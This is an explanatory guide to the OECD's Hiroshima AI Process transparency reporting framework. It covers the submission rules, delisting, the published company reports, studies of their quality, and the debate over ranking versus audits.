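The most detailed rules on submission come from the version 1 page, and the OECD repeated them in its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Since the launch, it has used shorter and sometimes different wording:

| Subject | Version 1 and the 2.0 pilot | Since the launch of 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The organisation attests that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge | The organisation is solely responsible for accuracy and confirms that it has internal authorisation |
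| Completeness | The organisation must answer every question | The form marks required questions and recommends questions by role |
| OECD checks | Eligible location, complete answers and working links | The OECD "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" content before publication |
| Publication | In full | In full, under the organisation's name |
| Updates | At least every 12 months, with possible requests for more information in between | The OECD invites organisations to update annually |

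The two descriptions of the OECD's checks are compatible, because the OECD can confirm that a link works without judging what is on the page. But its current disclaimer does not mention the three administrative checks, so they may no longer take place. Under both sets of rules, the OECD does not verify the substance of a report, such as a company's claim that it tests every model for cyber risks. The pilot rules allow the OECD to request supporting information privately, but do not specify when it would do so.

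The OECD does not redact anything, so the organisation has to remove any trade secrets or security details before it submits the report. It is safest to follow the stricter rule wherever the two columns differ, by answering every question, marking those that do not apply, and updating the report within 12 months.

Organisations can file at any time, but the OECD set 1 September 2026 as the cut-off for its next analysis of the reports.

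### A worked example: red-teaming

Red-teaming appears in the code and in every version of the questionnaire, but the OECD has changed what it asks:

| Document | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Code of Conduct, action 1 | Red-teaming as one of several testing methods that developers should combine |
| Pilot form, 2024 | A box for red-teaming, then a request to describe how the organisation does it before a system leaves development |
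| Version 1, 2025 | A request to describe testing before a system leaves development, with red-teaming as an example |
| Version 2.0, 2026 | Separate boxes for internal and independent red-teaming (question 2), and others on secure test environments (8), security testing (11) and published results (15) |

Version 2.0 makes it easier to count how many organisations use outside testers. Those that do can also say whether a national AI safety institute took part. But organisations are no longer asked to describe how they carry out red-teaming, so they can report red-teaming without describing their method.

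The definition of red-teaming is also a problem. In a footnote, the OECD describes it as imitating an adversary's attack on an organisation's security. Many AI developers also use the term for attempts to get dangerous advice or discriminatory output from a model, so two companies could tick the same box after doing quite different work.

The best place to add detail is question 2.A, on how an organisation decides to deploy a system. Take the company from the earlier example, whose testers got its model to write an attack on software that controls water pumps. It could write this vague answer:

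> We carry out rigorous red-teaming with internal and external experts before every major release. Senior leaders review the results and make sure that appropriate safeguards are in place.

A more informative answer might be:

> An outside firm tested this model for two weeks, with access to the same tools that customers will have. The firm focused on cyberattacks and obtained working attack code in 9 of 120 attempts. We restricted the full version to vetted security firms and retrained the public version, which produced working attack code in 2 of 120 attempts when retested. Our head of security approved the release and can block a release even if the product team objects. The firm tested only in English.

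Both answers are invented. A customer can learn from the second who did the testing, what they found, what the company changed and who made the decision. It also includes a limitation, and it doesn't explain how to carry out the attack. It covers two things that Bogen and colleagues suggest looking for: who has authority over high-risk decisions and whether safety staff are independent of product teams.

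The OECD would publish either answer without checking it. The informative answer could still be false, but the testing firm or a former employee could contradict its specific claims. The first answer would be hard to disprove because it claims so little.

### The HAIP Brand and delisting

An organisation that commits to the code and completes the questionnaire can appear under the "HAIP Brand". Under the rules for version 1 and the 2.0 pilot, the OECD displays the organisation's name, logo and report on the OECD.AI website. The Italian presidency proposed a brand in 2024 to identify participants.

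The OECD warns that recognition under the brand does not endorse an organisation's practices or systems, or certify that the organisation complies with the code. A company may fairly say that it has published a HAIP report, but it should not call itself "HAIP certified". Buyers should not treat the logo as evidence that someone has inspected the company's systems.

The pilot rules give four grounds on which the OECD may remove an organisation from the brand page:

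- it was not based in an eligible jurisdiction
- it has not completed the questionnaire for more than a year
- it did not respond in time to a request for a further submission
- it acted inconsistently with its report, or gave information that was not accurate and true to the best of its knowledge.

Only the last ground concerns the truth of a report. The OECD does not verify the substance, so it would probably have to learn of a false statement from someone else, such as a journalist, customer or member of staff. The rules do not specify how to make a complaint, who would decide it or whether the organisation could appeal.

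There is no known case of delisting. All 25 organisations that had reported by May 2026 were still on the OECD's list of published reports in late November, although nine of them, including Amazon, SoftBank and Preferred Networks, had no new report on the list for more than a year. This doesn't prove that none was delisted, because the OECD could remove an organisation from the brand page and keep its old report available. But nothing on the list suggests that the OECD has enforced the annual reporting requirement, which is the easiest of the four grounds for delisting to check.

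## Reading the published reports and judging what they show

By the end of November 2026, at least 44 organisations had published a report through the OECD. Nineteen filed in the first round, which ended in April 2025, and five more had joined by late November 2025. Infosys, an Indian IT company, became the 25th in December. The total was still 25 when the OECD introduced version 2.0 in May 2026. Another 35 reports have appeared since, 16 from organisations that had reported before and 19 from new ones.

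### Who has reported and who has not

Bogen and colleagues counted nine Japanese and seven American organisations among the first 24. Canada and Germany had two each, and Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea had one each. Eighteen had at least 250 employees. None of the 24 was French, but ten of the 35 reports from 2026 came from French organisations. France's G7 presidency and the Paris launch of version 2.0 probably explain much of the rise.

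Most of the newcomers use AI or build applications with it. They include RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, and Jus Mundi, a legal research company. Cohere is the only well-known developer of large models among the newcomers. Readers can therefore learn more from the newer reports about how ordinary businesses manage AI than about the most advanced systems, which are the subject of the code.

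The table shows where some of the best-known model developers stood at the end of November 2026. The page counts come from the appendix to the study by Bogen and colleagues.

| Developer | Report in 2025 | Pledge in May 2026 | Report in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 60 pages | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 30 pages | Yes | Yes |
| Google | 28 pages | Probably | Probably |
| Amazon | 23 pages | Yes | No |
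| AI21 | 12 pages | No | No |
| Anthropic | 10 pages | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral AI | No | Yes | No |
| Meta | No | No | No |

Google's position in 2026 is uncertain because the OECD's lists of pledges and reports each have a blank where its name would fit.

Meta is the most noticeable absence, since it belonged to the task force that helped write the questionnaire. Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the task force's 17 members had filed by the time of their study. Elon Musk's xAI has not filed either, nor has any Chinese developer.

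### Pledges and reports

When the OECD launched version 2.0, it published the names of more than 50 organisations that had promised to complete the new form. About 20 of them had done so by the end of November. Amazon, Mistral AI, SoftBank, Capgemini and Zalando were among those that had not. They may still file, but until they do, their pledges show only that they intend to. Anthropic, NTT and Hitachi filed although they had not been on the list.

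The OECD has not yet published its next analysis. The cutoff for including reports has moved from 1 September 2026 to 15 January 2027, according to the OECD's blog post of 23 November, *Inside AI risk management*. The post introduces a series on the 31 reports that organisations submitted between June and September. Until the full analysis appears, most of the evidence about the reports' quality concerns version 1.

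### Three studies of the first reports

The OECD published its own analysis in September 2025. Perset and Fialho Esposito, in *How are AI developers managing risks?*, examined 20 reports across the questionnaire's seven areas. In its summary, the OECD (2025) emphasised that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing and AI tools for studying how models behave. The study is useful as a description of what companies report. But the OECD was studying a framework that it designed and runs, and its evidence came from the companies' own accounts. (The OECD's blog post of November 2026 gives the impression that the analysis covered all 25 reports from 2025. It covered 20, and the other five appeared after it came out.)

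Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, noted that the reports covered by the same analysis varied widely, partly because the form had so little structure. He also noted that organisations often mentioned EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI, which makes it hard to credit the Hiroshima code with the practices they describe.

*Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) draws on interviews with people who had written the reports at 11 of the first 19 organisations. The three Japanese academics held the interviews in April and May 2025, then met in Tokyo with most of the interviewees, government officials and other experts. Seven of the 11 companies were Japanese, and the other four were Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. Interviews lasted 30 to 45 minutes per company. Interviewees spoke anonymously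 and for themselves rather than their companies, which may have made them franker. Some sessions included several companies at once, which may have made them less frank.

The sample leaves out many of the organisations that would have been most useful for comparison. Anthropic, TELUS and AI21 did not take part, and neither did the smallest firms. The academics also interviewed no company that had decided against reporting, so they could not learn why some firms stay away.

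Bogen and colleagues, from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, read 24 reports, received 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had helped design the framework, civil society representatives, and staff at large developers and deployers. They sought out people who knew little about the process and organisations that knew about it but had not filed a report.

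The survey's respondents came from LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels. This is a convenience sample, made up of people who were easy to reach, so the results cannot represent the whole AI industry. About half of the respondents had heard of the framework but didn't know it in detail. Awareness among companies in general is probably lower, since people on AI policy mailing lists are more likely than most to have heard of it.

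The study also discloses ties to companies whose reports it covers. Google, Microsoft and Amazon give Brookings unrestricted donations, and one of the ten authors, Joshua Meltzer, had left for a policy job at Amazon Web Services before the study came out. Brookings says that donations did not influence the findings, and the study's fairly critical treatment of large developers is some reassurance of that.

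### What the first reports contain

The 24 reports range from 9 to 60 pages. Bogen and colleagues found that 13 described practices across the whole company, ten combined company policies with details of particular models, and one focused on models. Eight organisations wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers, while the rest took a mixed or different approach. A customer comparing two suppliers could easily be comparing a report on a single product with one on a whole company.

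A report's length is a poor guide to its substance. TELUS Digital's report is the second longest, at 43 pages, although the company marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems. About a third of the organisations relied heavily on links to other documents, and about a third answered some questions by referring to earlier answers.

The bigger problem is that companies described their red-teaming programmes and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates, test scores or other figures that would show whether these worked. Most did not clearly separate measures already in use from those they were planning or trying out. A sentence such as "we monitor our models for misuse" could describe a system that has run for years or one that a team hopes to build.

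The study found different habits in different kinds of company:

- Developers of foundation models often relied on policies and other documents that they had published themselves, and were vague about how those policies worked in practice.
- Telecoms and IT services companies described ethics committees, legal reviews and security procedures in detail, but had little to say about risks particular to frontier models.
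- Smaller developers tended to write well about testing and briefly about governance. Some used the report partly as advertising.

Companies with the most staff and public attention sometimes gave less detail than small ones. Bogen and colleagues suggest that large developers prefer to control what they disclose through their own publications. These companies may also have seen no point in repeating material they had already written for someone else.

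#### What companies gain from reporting

Ema and colleagues found that companies wrote for five audiences: international bodies, policymakers, business partners, the general public and their own employees. A report meant for a client's engineers will differ from one meant for shareholders, so some of the variation between reports reflects purpose as well as effort. Ema and colleagues propose that each organisation name its main audience at the start of its report.

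The most consistent benefit was better internal coordination. Many interviewees said that preparing the report made departments talk to each other and agree on who was responsible for what. Several Japanese companies also found this coordination one of the hardest parts of the work. Other companies found reporting easier because they could mostly rearrange information that was already public, but they presumably learned less from it.

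This evidence is plausible but thin. It comes from people who wrote the reports and have reason to think the work was worthwhile. Bogen and colleagues surveyed organisations that had filed reports and asked whether the process had encouraged changes to their internal policies, but they do not report how many said yes. Neither study shows that a company made a system safer because it filed a report.

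### One question, two answers

Microsoft's April 2025 report is the longest, and Anthropic's, from the same month, is one of the shortest. In the first section, both companies answered a question about how they test a system, for example by red-teaming, before it leaves development.

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers in one sentence, which sends readers to a section of the company's Transparency Hub, a website about its safety practices. Most of its other answers do the same. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers in more than 400 words, explaining that the company combines testing by people, automated attacks and automated measurement. Product teams test most systems, while a separate AI Red Team tests those the company considers high-risk.

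Here is what an outsider could verify:

| Claim | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| Microsoft released PyRIT, a red-teaming tool, in February 2024 | The release and the code, which are public |
| Microsoft has used a published method for automated measurement | The method, but not how well Microsoft applies it |
| Microsoft's AI Red Team is independent of product teams | That the team exists, but its independence only with access to staff or records |
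| Microsoft reviews product teams' testing before launch | Very little without internal records |
| Anthropic describes its risk assessments on its hub | What the hub contains now, but not necessarily what it contained in April 2025 |

Microsoft's answer is more useful to someone who reads only the report. Microsoft explains who does the testing and how it decides which team is responsible. But the easiest claims to verify are about a tool that it gives to other people. The answer contains no test results for Microsoft's own models and no mention of a release that the company delayed or changed because of testing. The report also contains some padding, such as an introductory paragraph that appears twice in the first answer.

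Anthropic's report links to documents that give more detail than its answers do. One is the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a technical document about that model, and the company states that its public documentation includes the results of evaluations and red-teaming. A reader who follows the links might therefore learn more about a particular model from Anthropic's report than from Microsoft's.

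The drawback is that the hub changes. By July 2026, Anthropic was using it to describe a framework for complying with SB 53, a California law on frontier AI that only passed in September 2025. Someone who follows the links today will not see exactly what Anthropic linked to when it filed.

Both companies answered "yes" to the next question, which was whether they use incident reports to identify risks. The form required no further detail, so a reader cannot tell whether they do this in the same way or how often.

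Bogen and colleagues suggest several things to look for in an answer about risk, which are a better test than its length. A good answer explains how the organisation decides which risks matter most, which harms it covers, at what stage a system needs approval, and whether the board oversees the process. If the report does not cover these points, a buyer can ask the supplier about them.

### Early results from version 2.0

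The new form has made it easier to count what organisations report. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December 2026, found that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy AI agents. Twenty of the 26 reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and 16 explained how they deal with agents when managing risk throughout a system's life.

Only eight organisations described assessments that went beyond the model to include its tools, data, memory and connections to other systems. This matters because an agent that can only read a calendar is much less dangerous than one running on the same model with access to a company's bank account. One of these organisations, a firm with fewer than ten employees, checks each AI tool for "what it could do without human action".

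These figures measure only what organisations report, and some may have controls they did not mention. The counts also give a tiny consultancy the same weight as Microsoft, so a practice that 77% of organisations report may not cover 77% of the agents in use.

### The dispute over ranking

At the Tokyo meeting in June 2025, Ema and colleagues showed participants criteria for judging the reports and a sample ranking. Some participants objected strongly. Ema and colleagues came to share much of this concern, and now argue that companies should get credit for being open in their reports. They warn auditors, rating agencies and journalists against simple scores, citing Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming for it. For example, if a ranking gave points for mentioning outside testers, companies would mention them even if the testers did very little.

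A ranking could also penalize companies for honest reporting. A company that admits it tested a model only in English might score lower than a competitor that does not mention languages. Because reporting is voluntary, a company that expects a bad score can also stop filing.

These worries are reasonable, but some of the people who raised them worked for companies that would be ranked. The first reports were also vague and hard to verify even though nobody was scoring them, so not ranking companies has not been enough to make them candid.

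Bogen and colleagues think the lack of comparability means that a company with unusually good practices gains little from reporting, because outsiders cannot tell that it is better than its competitors. They recommend more figures, minimum expectations for some answers, and a website that lets readers filter reports by type and size of organisation. They acknowledge that companies may resist comparison if it would expose their weaknesses, and that asking for too much detail could put off small firms.

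The companies have some influence over the outcome. Microsoft said it contributed to an informal task force behind version 2.0, IT Brief UK reported. It also argues that the industry needs common benchmarks, because organisations that measure risks differently cannot usefully compare their progress.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, is a scored alternative to the Hiroshima reports. For the 2025 edition, the researchers scored each company on 100 indicators of what it discloses about its models. Readers can quickly compare companies' totals, and the researchers can score a company that does not cooperate, whereas Meta can stay out of the Hiroshima reports by not filing. But the index measures openness, so a company could score well by publishing full details of a dangerous model.

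Disclosing audits would avoid many of the problems of a ranking. Bogen and colleagues want organisations to state which parts of a report someone has independently checked, who did it, when, and what they found. Ema and colleagues also consider verification essential, but would prefer to handle audits outside the HAIP framework. The two positions are compatible because an outside firm could carry out the audit under separate rules and the company could describe the result in its report. For instance, an auditor could confirm that Microsoft's AI Red Team can report a serious problem without a product manager's approval. A customer would learn more from that than from another page about the company's commitment to testing, and nobody would have to decide whether Microsoft deserves a higher score than Anthropic.
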